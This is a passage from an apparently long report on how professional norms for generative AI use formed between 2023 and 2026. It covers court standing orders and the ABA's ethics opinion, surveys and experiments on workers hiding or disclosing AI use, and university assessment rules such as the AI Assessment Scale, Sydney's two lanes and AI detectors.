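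Johnston's order partly commented on the others. On the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, he described some standing orders as "terse reminders" to follow existing rules, and called such reminders "unfortunately necessary". He thought a reasonable order on AI would be a reminder of this kind. eDiscovery Today's *AI Certification* (2023), a report for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, welcomed Johnston's order as a change from the certification orders.

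These orders got a lot of attention, but few judges issued them. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 by February 2024, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges. More than a third dated from May to July 2023, right after the news about Schwartz. Judges improvised rules for their own courtrooms, much as university instructors had for their syllabuses that winter, but a judge could throw out a brief or fine the lawyer who filed it. By November 2025, hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

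### The case against the orders

Maura Grossman, who teaches law and computer science, Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Daniel Brown, a computer scientist, argued that the orders added nothing to lawyers' existing duties. Rule 11 covers briefs, and Rule 26(g) imposes a similar duty when the two sides exchange evidence. Ethics rules in nearly every state also require lawyers to be competent, to be truthful to the court and to keep clients' information confidential. The three doubted that one more order would deter a lawyer who was not already deterred by sanctions, public humiliation and the possible loss of a licence.

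They also expected the orders to cause harm. A lawyer would have to find out whether each judge had an order and what it covered, and would risk punishment for misreading it. It was unclear whether correcting a brief with Grammarly, a writing assistant, counted as using AI. Legal databases also had AI features, and word processors soon would. A lawyer who names the tools behind a brief may also reveal strategy that the law normally lets lawyers keep private. And the orders might scare people who could not afford a lawyer away from a tool that could help them write a readable complaint.

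The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, compared two lawyers who use ChatGPT. One leaves the research, reasoning and drafting to it, while the other uses it only to make a finished argument clearer. If both must disclose that they used AI, a judge may distrust both, and the careful lawyer may decide that clearer prose isn't worth the suspicion. Baronchelli has a similar worry about scientists who must declare that ChatGPT polished their English.

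A requirement can't be both redundant and a heavy new burden. Certifying that citations have been checked takes a minute and adds no new duty for a careful lawyer. Disclosure does add work, because lawyers must name tools, mark passages and, in two California judges' courts, save their prompts. The objection is therefore strong against disclosure and considerably weaker against certification, although even a harmless certificate can lead to mistakes if every judge words it differently. Grossman and colleagues also made an exception, seeing no problem with requiring people without lawyers to disclose any help they had in drafting, which fits badly with their concern for those people.

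They proposed that each court either adopt a single rule for all its judges, after publishing a draft and inviting comments, or simply post a warning. A public draft would let lawyers point out ambiguities, like the one about Grammarly, before anyone was punished.

### What the judges wanted

Judge Peter Kang of California told Law360 that lawyers caught with invented cases kept saying they had not known AI could produce false information. He saw his order as a way to teach them, and hoped it would show the public that courts were aware of the problem. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". She considered her AI order similar to her existing requirement that people representing themselves disclose help from a lawyer who was not appearing in the case.

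Kang's argument is stronger than the charge of redundancy suggests. Rule 11 is general, and a lawyer can know it well without knowing that chatbots invent cases. Lawyers saw that warning in Starr's certificate before they wrote anything. The certificate also made it harder to plead ignorance afterwards, which matters where a judge has to find bad faith. In Castel's court, a lawyer who honestly trusted ChatGPT and withdrew the brief at the first complaint might have escaped punishment, but would have had a much weaker excuse after signing a certificate about checking AI text.

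But this argument supports telling lawyers about the danger, which Johnston did without asking them to disclose or certify anything. Neither side had measurements showing that lawyers filed fewer invented cases before judges who had issued orders, or that lawyers had given up useful tools because of them. Grossman told Law360 in early 2024 that she expected fake citations to fade as lawyers learned the limits of AI, a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

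### The Fifth Circuit proposes a rule and drops it

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, tried the method that Grossman, Grimm and Brown had recommended by publishing a draft rule for all its cases on November 21, 2023 and asking for comments. Everyone who filed a document would have to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it, or that a human had checked all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy and approved it. The court could strike the document and punish its signer for a material misrepresentation.

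The Fifth Circuit (2024) listed seventeen commenters, who disagreed widely. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, called the rule unnecessary, noting that a lazy lawyer could already copy someone else's brief from the internet. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook added that the certificate could lead to side disputes about the certificate. At the other extreme, the Florida firm Carlton Fields had banned generative AI from its legal work, and its chief executive thought the draft "almost worse than no policy at all". He wrote that it would let a lawyer have ChatGPT write the brief and a first-year associate confirm that the cases existed, without anyone doing the research that might have turned up a better argument.

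Some proposed smaller changes. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, objected to the words "a human" because he thought a lawyer should do the reviewing in a case with lawyers. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, writing for himself and Grossman, suggested deleting any mention of AI and having everyone certify that the citations and legal analysis had been reviewed for accuracy. This would have settled the question about Grammarly, since the tool a lawyer used would no longer matter.

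The seventeen commenters chose to write in, so they are a poor sample of the profession. Still, some firms clearly had their own rules a year after ChatGPT came out. These ranged from a complete ban to open encouragement, but the commenters shared the older norm that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents.

On June 10, 2024 the Fifth Circuit announced in *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* that it would not adopt a special rule "at this time". The court reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) linked the decision to objections from lawyers, who had not offered a norm of their own for the court to adopt.

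Grimm called the Fifth Circuit's decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, hoped that judges who had issued orders would now revoke them. By then there were 28 orders, and few judges revoked theirs.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the court's chief judge, Jennifer Walker Elrod, recalled the court's view that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. She wrote that invented citations had since become an even greater problem, with one database listing 239 American cases involving lawyers. This is evidence against the view that Rule 11 would be enough. It doesn't show that the certificate would have worked, because many more lawyers were using AI by 2026, and a lawyer who doesn't check citations may also sign a certificate without reading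 it.

Fuentes, whose order had been among the first four, changed his mind within a year. Law360 reported that he told a panel at the American Bar Association's 2024 annual meeting in Chicago that he had pulled the order back because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. A tracker kept by Ropes & Gray records a revision dated April 2, 2024, after which lawyers still had to disclose that they had used generative AI but no longer had to name the tool. Either he withdrew the order in two steps or the withdrawal was only partial. In both cases, he first dropped the detailed disclosure, which had been a new requirement for lawyers.

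### The bar association's opinion

The American Bar Association, a voluntary national body, publishes model ethics rules that most states follow when they write their binding ones. Its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, on July 29, 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT appeared. Regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania had already issued opinions or guidance, and Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the committee drew on many of the same ethical rules. Such opinions carry weight with state regulators but don't bind them.

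The committee wrote that competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts in AI. They can get that understanding from their own study or from someone knowledgeable, and they have to keep it up to date.

How much checking lawyers must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of several hundred contracts might first test the tool on a smaller set, reading those contracts in full. If the summaries are accurate, the committee would not necessarily expect a manual review of the rest. The standard is stricter for court papers, where lawyers must review the analysis and the citations and correct any errors before filing.

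The committee was strictest about confidentiality. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's information could later appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool. The client has to understand the risk and why the lawyer wants to take it, so a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

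Lawyers have no general duty to tell clients that they use AI. They must do so if the client asks, if the contract requires it, or if the output will influence an important decision in the case, such as whether to settle based on an AI prediction of the outcome. By contrast, Baylson's order required lawyers to tell the court about any use of AI.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time actually spent. If instructing an AI tool to write a draft takes fifteen minutes, the lawyer can bill for those fifteen minutes and the time spent reviewing the result, but not for the hours the draft would once have taken. It may also be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee for a job that AI has made much faster. Lawyers generally can't bill a client for learning to use the tool.

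Nearly all of the opinion restates old duties. The committee applied the model rules to a new tool and didn't survey how lawyers were using AI. The association had said in 1993 that a lawyer who finishes faster bills fewer hours, and since 2012 it had told lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology. The contract example and the warning about standard consent clauses come closest to being new, but they are the committee's own reasoning rather than a record of what lawyers already did. They also leave much open, such as how large a test must be. The law firm Katten wrote in *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* that the opinion might raise as many questions as it answered.

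The advice on fees is the most demanding for lawyers, because those who bill by the hour and follow it earn less from every draft that AI speeds up. It is also the hardest for others to check. Opposing lawyers can look up an invented case, but a client billed for six hours usually can't tell that the work took one.

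## Hidden use, and why many private habits never became shared norms, 2023 to 2026

Colleagues often can't tell any better than clients how much of a piece of work came from a chatbot. This makes it hard for them to form the beliefs about each other that, according to Bicchieri, a norm depends on. Between 2023 and 2026, many professionals kept their use of AI to themselves, including their good habits.

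### How much use people hid

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on the subject, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people, including over 32,000 workers. Of those workers, 58% intentionally used AI on the job.

Companies with something to sell ran most of the other surveys. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports on one by Ivanti, an IT software company. Kurtuy (2026), in *The AI Workplace Audit*, presents one by the résumé service Novorésumé, and Shadow AI Watch gives more of that survey's results on secrecy. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites one by ResumeBuilder, another résumé service. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, ran its own survey.

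| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as hiding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | Employees in 47 countries | Hiding AI use and presenting AI-generated work as one's own | 57% |
| Ivanti, in EMARKETER | 2025 | Office workers in six countries who use AI | Keeping it secret from the employer | 32% |
| Novorésumé, in Shadow AI Watch | 2026 | US full-time workers who use AI | Not being transparent about it | 53% |
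| The same survey | 2026 | The same workers | Having a manager who has no idea | About 12% |
| ResumeBuilder, in Caldwell | April 2026 | US full-time workers anxious about layoffs | Never telling the manager that AI was doing the work | 62.8% |
| Atlassian | April to May 2026 | US knowledge workers | Not being entirely open with managers and peers | Just over 20% |

Much of the spread comes from how the surveys worded their questions. In the Novorésumé survey, more than half of AI users were not transparent about their use, but only 23% of that group thought their manager did not know, which gives the 12% figure. Someone who tells a coworker about using ChatGPT but leaves it out of the weekly report could count as open in one survey and secretive in another. The ResumeBuilder figure covers only people who already feared for their jobs, and it rose to 74.3% at companies that had laid people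 off.

The fall from 57% to 20% therefore doesn't establish a trend. A reasonable guess for 2026 is that between a fifth and a half of American AI users hid something about their AI use from the people they worked with, while far fewer told their manager nothing about it.

In Ivanti's survey, 36% of the people who hid their AI use said they liked having a "secret advantage", 27% said they did not want others to question their abilities, and 24% pointed to AI's poor public image. In 2024 Fortune had reported a simpler explanation from research by the messaging company Slack: workers did not know the rules and couldn't predict what their manager would think.

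All of these surveys rely on people to report their own AI use. Someone who hides AI from an employer may also hide it in a questionnaire, especially one sent to a work address. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less use for themselves than for others. Some of that gap may come from shame, and some from overestimating how much others use AI. Surveys also can't show whether colleagues had guessed, or whether the person checked the hidden work. Researchers can count disclosures in the public records of open-source projects, but most offices have no similar records.

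Some workers also hide that they avoid AI. Omni Calculator (2026) surveyed 918 employed Americans, and 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. The most common reason for limiting it was pride in their own work. An office could therefore contain both secret users and secret abstainers, and both groups could be wrong about what is normal.

### Good habits that nobody saw

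Even people in the technology industry had little guidance at first. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held seven online discussions in October and November 2023 with 30 American tech workers, including engineers, product managers, writers and policy analysts. The workers discussed AI that talks or writes like a person and responded to statements, including one that their work had clear guidelines for such AI.

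The tech workers in the study mostly relied on what their own jobs had taught them. Policy analysts worried about fraud, and one had left a transport startup because AI-generated identity documents were arriving faster than the company could handle them. User researchers worried that interviewees no longer believed they were talking to a human. An engineer still looked up errors on Stack Overflow because it seemed more trustworthy than a chatbot. These cautions were sensible, but each group saw a different part of the problem. The discussions took place in ChatGPT's first year, so they don't show how much guidance tech workers had by December 2025, when the study appeared.

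Between December 2024 and January 2025, Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AI at work at least weekly, among them a trainee solicitor, an accountant, software engineers and university lecturers. The interviewees removed signs of AI because they feared being judged and because generic phrasing made the work worse, and these reasons often overlapped. The solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues, who would have asked why she didn't do the work by hand with books. Being able to fix the phrasing also felt like proof of expertise. One lecturer made sure his own writing contained none of the words on his university's list of those that suggest a student has used AI.

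This second motive leads colleagues to see AI use that is worse than average. Someone who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft also removes the evidence that a chatbot wrote it, so colleagues mainly recognise AI in work that was neither checked nor rewritten. This probably makes them think less of AI users in general. A bid writer in the study could spot her colleagues' unedited ChatGPT text and teased them about it, but she would have had no occasion to praise those who edited well.

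Because people hid their AI use, they also misjudged one another. A junior data analyst was surprised to learn that his boss used AI, because he had assumed only junior staff did. A cybersecurity engineer thought everyone at her company used it but that "no one is saying it to each other" because the policies were still in draft. Another man fixed a colleague's spreadsheet with a chatbot and let her credit the work to his own brilliance.

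Practices spread quickly where people did talk about AI. One software engineer's team discussed it in weekly meetings, where he learned that it could write tests for his code. The accountant confirmed AI answers with senior staff or colleagues, so other people could see the habit and come to expect it. A sample of nineteen volunteers can't show how common either pattern is. The study also left out workplaces that prohibited AI, where the incentive to hide its use would have been strongest.

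### What it costs to admit using AI

Experiments suggest that people who feared judgement had good reason to. Schilke and Reimann, of the University of Arizona, published 13 experiments in 2025 with more than 5,000 participants in total, and in each one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading. It also reports that investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

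Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A certificate like Judge Starr's might therefore make people trust a careful lawyer somewhat less.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied a wider set of judgements in four preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 people. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task with an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those with the AI tool expected colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone they had used it. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two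 groups, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and said how often they used AI. Another 1,718 acted as managers and chose whom to hire for such a task, knowing their own pay depended on how well the person did. Managers who never used AI tended to choose people who didn't use it either, while frequent users preferred people who used it daily. Because the managers could lose money by acting on a prejudice, their choices are better evidence than ratings on a scale that admitting to AI use can hurt someone's chances of being hired.

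Professionals judged their peers in much the same way. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only whether they were told its writer had used AI. The engineers rated the AI user's competence 9% lower on average, and the difference was larger when the writer was a woman or an older worker. A disclosure rule could therefore penalize some people more than others for identical work.

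*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest numbers for medicine. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins each read one of three versions of a case in which a doctor prescribes a new drug for diabetes, then rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a doctor who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 for one who relied mainly on it to decide.

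The lowest score may not reflect prejudice, because a doctor who lets software decide may really be less skilled. The middle score is harder to defend, because that doctor made a decision first and then checked it, as a cautious colleague might recommend, and still lost almost a full point. On average, the same clinicians rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments.

Patients may react similarly, though less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, a doctor's competence rating fell from 3.85 to 3.71 when the description mentioned AI only for administrative work. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32.

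In nearly all of these studies, people judged a stranger from a short description that gave few facts besides the stranger's AI use. Reif made this point to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, and thought the effect might be weaker for someone whose colleagues already knew them as a hard worker. The direction of the effect is consistent enough to take seriously, but the percentages probably overstate its size among people who have worked together for years.

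### How a voluntary disclosure norm unravels

Suppose a client would trust a designer 20% less if the designer disclosed using AI, and 40% less (an illustrative figure) if someone else exposed it. The designer would then lose less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half, and in most offices it is likely much lower.

How much disclosing AI use damages trust also depends on whether other people disclose it. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that disclosure first makes a person's way of working seem atypical, then less committed and less authentic, and trust falls. AI use looks atypical partly because so few people admit to it, so each person who keeps quiet about it makes disclosure more damaging for the rest.

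Suppose ten colleagues all use AI and disclose it. Each values their own honesty at a different whole number of points from 1 to 10, and stops disclosing when the penalty for disclosure exceeds that number. The penalty starts at 2.5 points and rises by one for each colleague who stops. The two who value honesty least stop first, which raises the penalty to 4.5, so two more stop. The penalty then rises to 6.5 and 8.5, and four more stop. At 10.5, the last two stop as well. If the penalty had started at 0.5 points, all ten would have kept disclosing.

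In this example the most honest colleagues keep disclosing longest, and they lose 8.5 points for a disclosure that once lost them 2.5. In a real workplace they might stop disclosing sooner, because someone who won't lie and can't risk the penalty can stop using AI. A manager may also promote a colleague who used it and never said so. The norm can then lose its most honest followers first, while people who never disclosed keep using AI and keep their reputations. Schilke and Reimann warn that disclosure can encourage concealment and penalise the people who comply.

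A mandatory disclosure rule helps only if someone enforces it. If everyone discloses, AI use stops looking unusual and nobody gains by keeping quiet. But if no one can catch those who stay silent, a mandatory rule hurts honest people as much as a voluntary one does. The instructors who asked students to disclose AI use in 2023 had this problem.

### Exposure, and whether the penalty will fade

Disclosure may still be the safer choice when exposure is likely. In the last five of their 2025 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when a third party revealed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

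But the people who get exposed are mostly the careless ones. Avianca's lawyers exposed Schwartz because the cases in his brief did not exist. If he had looked up every case and removed the false ones, they would have had no reason to suspect ChatGPT. The threat of exposure therefore gives people a stronger reason to check their work than to disclose that they used AI. The checking is useful, but colleagues still don't see it.

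Some evidence supports the other reply, that the penalty will shrink as AI becomes ordinary. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that 13% of the 23,700 American employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI daily, up from 4% in 2023. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, where AI users seemed slightly better suited. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports far less criticism of people who use AI for practical tasks like writing code than of those who use it for social ones.

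*Inspired or entitled?* (2026) adds that once AI tools are standard, knowing who uses them tells an observer less, and people respond more to the quality of the work. This is plausible, because few people now judge an accountant for using a spreadsheet. One lecturer whom Xia and colleagues interviewed already saw no more reason to mention using AI than to mention using Excel. If that view spreads, the stigma could disappear without disclosure becoming normal.

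So far, familiarity alone has not removed the penalty for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear, and the engineers who marked down AI-assisted code worked in one of the fields where AI spread fastest.

In the most recent test, in March and April 2026, Atlassian asked 961 American knowledge workers to judge the same email from an imaginary colleague, with or without a note about AI. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Yet 94% of workers in Atlassian's survey that spring said they used AI themselves.

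The laziness penalty almost vanished among people who said their team celebrates AI. Atlassian concludes that company culture is the remedy. It may be right, but it has an interest in companies adopting AI tools, and it did not assign people to teams at random. People who already like AI are probably more likely to join such teams or to describe their own team that way. The result fits the idea that open approval matters more than how many people use AI, but doesn't prove it.

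### Where doctoral students draw the line

People might hide their AI use and still privately agree on what is acceptable. The best evidence on this in science comes from *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026), which uses a survey that *Nature* ran in May and June 2025. In it, 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine from 107 countries said how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks. About 52% were comfortable with using it to summarise the literature and 31% were uncomfortable. For writing a research article, 31% were comfortable and 50% were uncomfortable.

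Angelini and Lyrvall then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found four:

- **Division of labour (44%).** More comfortable with AI for finding and summarising papers than for writing, analysing data or designing experiments.
- **Status quo (34%).** Uncomfortable with AI for every task, though less so for the literature.
- **All-purpose (16%).** Comfortable with AI throughout.
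- **Undecided (7%).** Mostly answered "don't know".

The largest group's boundary makes sense because writing and analysis are closer to what a scientist claims credit for, but it is blurry, since about a third of that group were comfortable with using AI to write an article. Students in their first two years did not differ detectably from later ones, so there is no sign that newcomers were arriving with a settled view. A rule that requires people to disclose only whether they used AI would miss what they used it for, which seems to matter to most of these students.

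Angelini and Lyrvall acknowledge that comfort with a use of AI is not a norm. A student may dislike using AI for data analysis because it makes mistakes, without thinking that others ought to avoid it. The survey did not ask what students thought other researchers did or would disapprove of, which are the beliefs Bicchieri's definition requires. The students could agree with each other more than they realise, as the landlords in the 1972 study did. Participants also volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for doctoral students in general.

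More senior academics weren't discussing their AI use either. Selwyn's *Academic (mis)uses of GenAI* describes an anonymous survey, run from December 2025 to March 2026, about uses that colleagues might consider inappropriate. More than 200 academics responded, with examples ranging from polishing a sentence to generating a whole ethics application. Some saw nothing wrong with what they did, while others felt guilty and avoided the subject with colleagues because they feared seeming lazy or stupid.

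Several people who defended their use of AI said that the ideas were theirs and that they took responsibility for the final text. This accountability is easier to maintain in secret than disclosure or checking, because the author's name is on the paper whether or not anyone knows how they wrote it.

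## Teachers' classroom rules become school and university policy, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who sets coursework has to tell students how they may use AI, while academics can keep the rules for their own work to themselves. After the bans and syllabus statements of early 2023, some teachers began to set a permitted level of AI use for each assignment. Many also ran suspicious essays through detection software, and instructors generally kept deciding the rules for their own courses. By 2025, the leading public universities in all 50 American states had made it official policy to let instructors decide. Hundreds of schools and universities were using permission levels, though the people who devised them no longer presented them as a way to stop cheating, and several universities had turned off their detection software.

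### Five levels of permission

In March 2023 Leon Furze, an Australian education consultant and former English teacher, wrote a blog post that proposed a scale for how much AI an assignment allows. Mike Perkins and Jason MacVaugh of British University Vietnam and Jasper Roe of James Cook University Singapore then asked about adapting it for higher education, as Furze recalls in *How (not) to use the AIAS* (2025). The four published it that year as the AI Assessment Scale. A teacher picks one of five levels for an assignment and explains it to the class. In *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (2024), Perkins, Roe and Furze changed every level:

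| Level | Original, 2023 | Revised, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI at any point | No AI, under supervision and without digital devices |
| 2 | AI for ideas and outlines, but no AI text in the final work | AI for planning, in a task that tests how students develop ideas |
| 3 | AI to polish the student's own writing, with the unpolished original in an appendix | AI may help with drafting, and the student has to evaluate and rework the result |
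| 4 | AI completes set parts of the task, and the student cites and discusses them | AI throughout, with a grade for how well the student directs it |
| 5 | AI throughout, without saying which parts | Students and teacher devise new uses of AI, mostly in advanced projects |

An example at level 2 shows the reason for the revision. In a film course, students plan a documentary with AI's help and submit the storyboard as an assignment worth 25% of the grade. The teacher can judge their planning whether or not they used AI. Under the original level 2, a student could get an outline from a chatbot at home, promise to write the essay alone, and then have the chatbot write it too, and the teacher might not be able to tell.

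The scale spread quickly. By the end of 2024 its authors knew of users in more than a dozen countries, and *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports translations into over thirty languages. The University of Stirling in Scotland based its guidance for students and staff on it. These adoptions and translations don't show how many students kept to the level of AI use they were allowed. Furze attributes its success to being in the right place at the right time, which is plausible because schools wanted something between a ban and free use, and anyone could copy and adapt the scale.

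Perkins and colleagues revised the scale for several reasons. The original's colours ran from red through amber to green, which made AI-free work look bad and unrestricted use look good. Some teachers had put a level on an old assignment without redesigning it. The appendix at level 3 proved little, because nobody could reliably verify that the student had written the "original" text either. Writing with AI had also become common, so Perkins and colleagues stopped trying to confine it to the top levels.

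Perkins, Roe and Furze also say the scale improved students' results and reduced misconduct, citing their own pilot study at British University Vietnam. Misconduct cases tend to fall when teachers permit what they used to punish, so the pilot is poor evidence that students obeyed the limits.

### Rules that depend on the student's cooperation

The most direct criticism comes from *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025), which separates "discursive" changes to assessment, which only give students instructions, from "structural" changes, which alter the task itself. A discursive change works only if students understand the instructions and choose to follow them. Telling students not to use AI on a take-home essay is discursive, while making each of them defend the essay in a ten-minute conversation is structural. In a passage that Carrigan (2026) quotes, Corbin, Dawson and Liu class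 traffic-light systems, the AI Assessment Scale and declarations of AI use as discursive. They call the belief that such rules control anything an "enforcement illusion".

Furze largely agrees. He wrote in 2025 that many students will respect a level but "a sizeable number won't", and that the scale was meant to help teachers design assignments. This is a fair defence of the revised version, which requires supervision at level 1, but it is less convincing for the many institutions that adopted the scale to set limits. According to Stirling's guidance, for instance, the scale helps to avoid misuse by setting boundaries.

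Honest students benefit from knowing what their teacher expects. But if a level isn't enforced, students who follow it may get lower grades than classmates who ignore it, much as people who disclose AI use at work can lose out to colleagues who don't.

### Sydney's two lanes, and what the regulators took up

In 2023 Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman, who worked on teaching innovation at the University of Sydney, proposed replacing such gradations with two "lanes". Lane 1 covers secure assessments, which students take in person under supervision, with or without AI. Lane 2 covers open assessments, where the university assumes that students may use AI and doesn't try to stop them. Liu and Bridgeman thought no option between the two was viable, because a teacher who allows some uses of AI in unsupervised work can't prevent others.

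Perkins and colleagues replied that two broad categories may leave students unsure what to do, and that levels are clearer. The approaches are compatible because a teacher could use a level as advice on an open assignment and rely on a supervised assignment for proof of learning. Corbin and colleagues, who include Liu, warn that the enforcement illusion remains in the open lane if a university labels an old essay assignment "open" and changes nothing else. Carrigan quotes the passage in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*.

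The University of Sydney wrote the two lanes into its policies on coursework, assessment and academic integrity. According to its *Navigating AI in Higher Education*, staff sorted every 2025 assessment into a lane, and each degree needed an assessment plan by the end of that year. Staff were to redesign courses in 2026, and by 2027 even online degrees would probably require some assessment in person. The University of New England, also in Australia, planned its own two lanes for the first trimester of 2026. According to UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA ‘Enacting Assessment Reform’*, staff cannot prohibit AI in the second lane.

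Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), took up the core of this argument but did not impose Sydney's model. At its request, every provider submitted an action plan on AI in July 2024. In May 2025 TEQSA announced that from 2026 it would move from educating universities about AI to regulating how they deal with it. Its *TAFE Talks* (2025), slides from July, says the agency would increasingly judge how providers manage the risk from AI when it registers them and accredits their courses.

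That September TEQSA published *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, who again include Liu. They warn that allowing any AI use in a task effectively allows it for the whole task in most cases, which is Sydney's objection to permission levels. They describe three ways to make sure that students have learned what their degree certifies:

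- **Across the whole degree.** Teaching staff jointly plan a limited number of supervised assessments, placed where they reveal most about students' progress.
- **In every subject.** Each subject has at least one secure task, and nobody can pass the subject without completing it satisfactorily.
- **A mixture.** Staff coordinate assessment across some groups of subjects and secure the others one by one.

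Securing every subject in a 24-subject degree takes at least 24 supervised tasks. A whole-degree plan might need only eight, for example, but individual academics would have to give up some control over how they assess their own students, and Lodge and colleagues expect resistance to this. They think the whole-degree approach is the most complete response to AI, but acknowledge that there are few successful examples in degrees where students choose many of their subjects. The document is explicitly not prescriptive, so universities can choose a route, but they still have to satisfy TEQSA that their graduates have learned what they should.

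England moved in the same direction in November 2026. *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that England's regulator, the Office for Students, expects "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) presents research by the regulator and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, involving more than 300 students and academic staff. The Guardian summarised the advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) disputed that reading and argued that universities could protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework.

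Secure assessment has its own weaknesses. In *Beyond Scales* (2026), Furze reports that some schools already cite the two lanes to justify high-stakes exams, although Sydney designed them for universities, where teachers have larger classes and know their students less well. Banning technology from the room can also disadvantage disabled students whose assistive software includes AI. Supervisors can keep AI out of an exam only if using it is a separate act that they can see, and smart glasses and other wearable devices make that less likely. Phillip Dawson, a critic of permission levels, confessed to a "secret worry" that universities might give up on excluding AI and never find an adequate substitute.

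### Detection software, and why universities switched it off

Teachers turned to detectors because they needed evidence to enforce a ban or a permission level on work done at home. In April 2023 Turnitin added an AI detector to its plagiarism checker, which many universities already used, so many teachers got one without having to ask. The company said the tool wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written documents.

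Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and even a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector in July because of low accuracy. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The detectors classed an average of 61% of those essays as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

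Those numbers are for 2023 software. When Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared detectors in 2025, the best commercial one almost never flagged medium-length or long human-written passages as AI-generated. But even an accurate detector can't show whether the student had permission to use AI, or whether the ideas were the student's own. Students can also rewrite a chatbot's text, or pay for software that disguises it.

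AI detectors can draw many people into disputes. The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. A dismissal doesn't prove that the student wrote the essay unaided, but those students still had to defend themselves. The university abandoned Turnitin's detector in March 2025, and Curtin University, in Perth, decided to switch off the same detector from January 2026.

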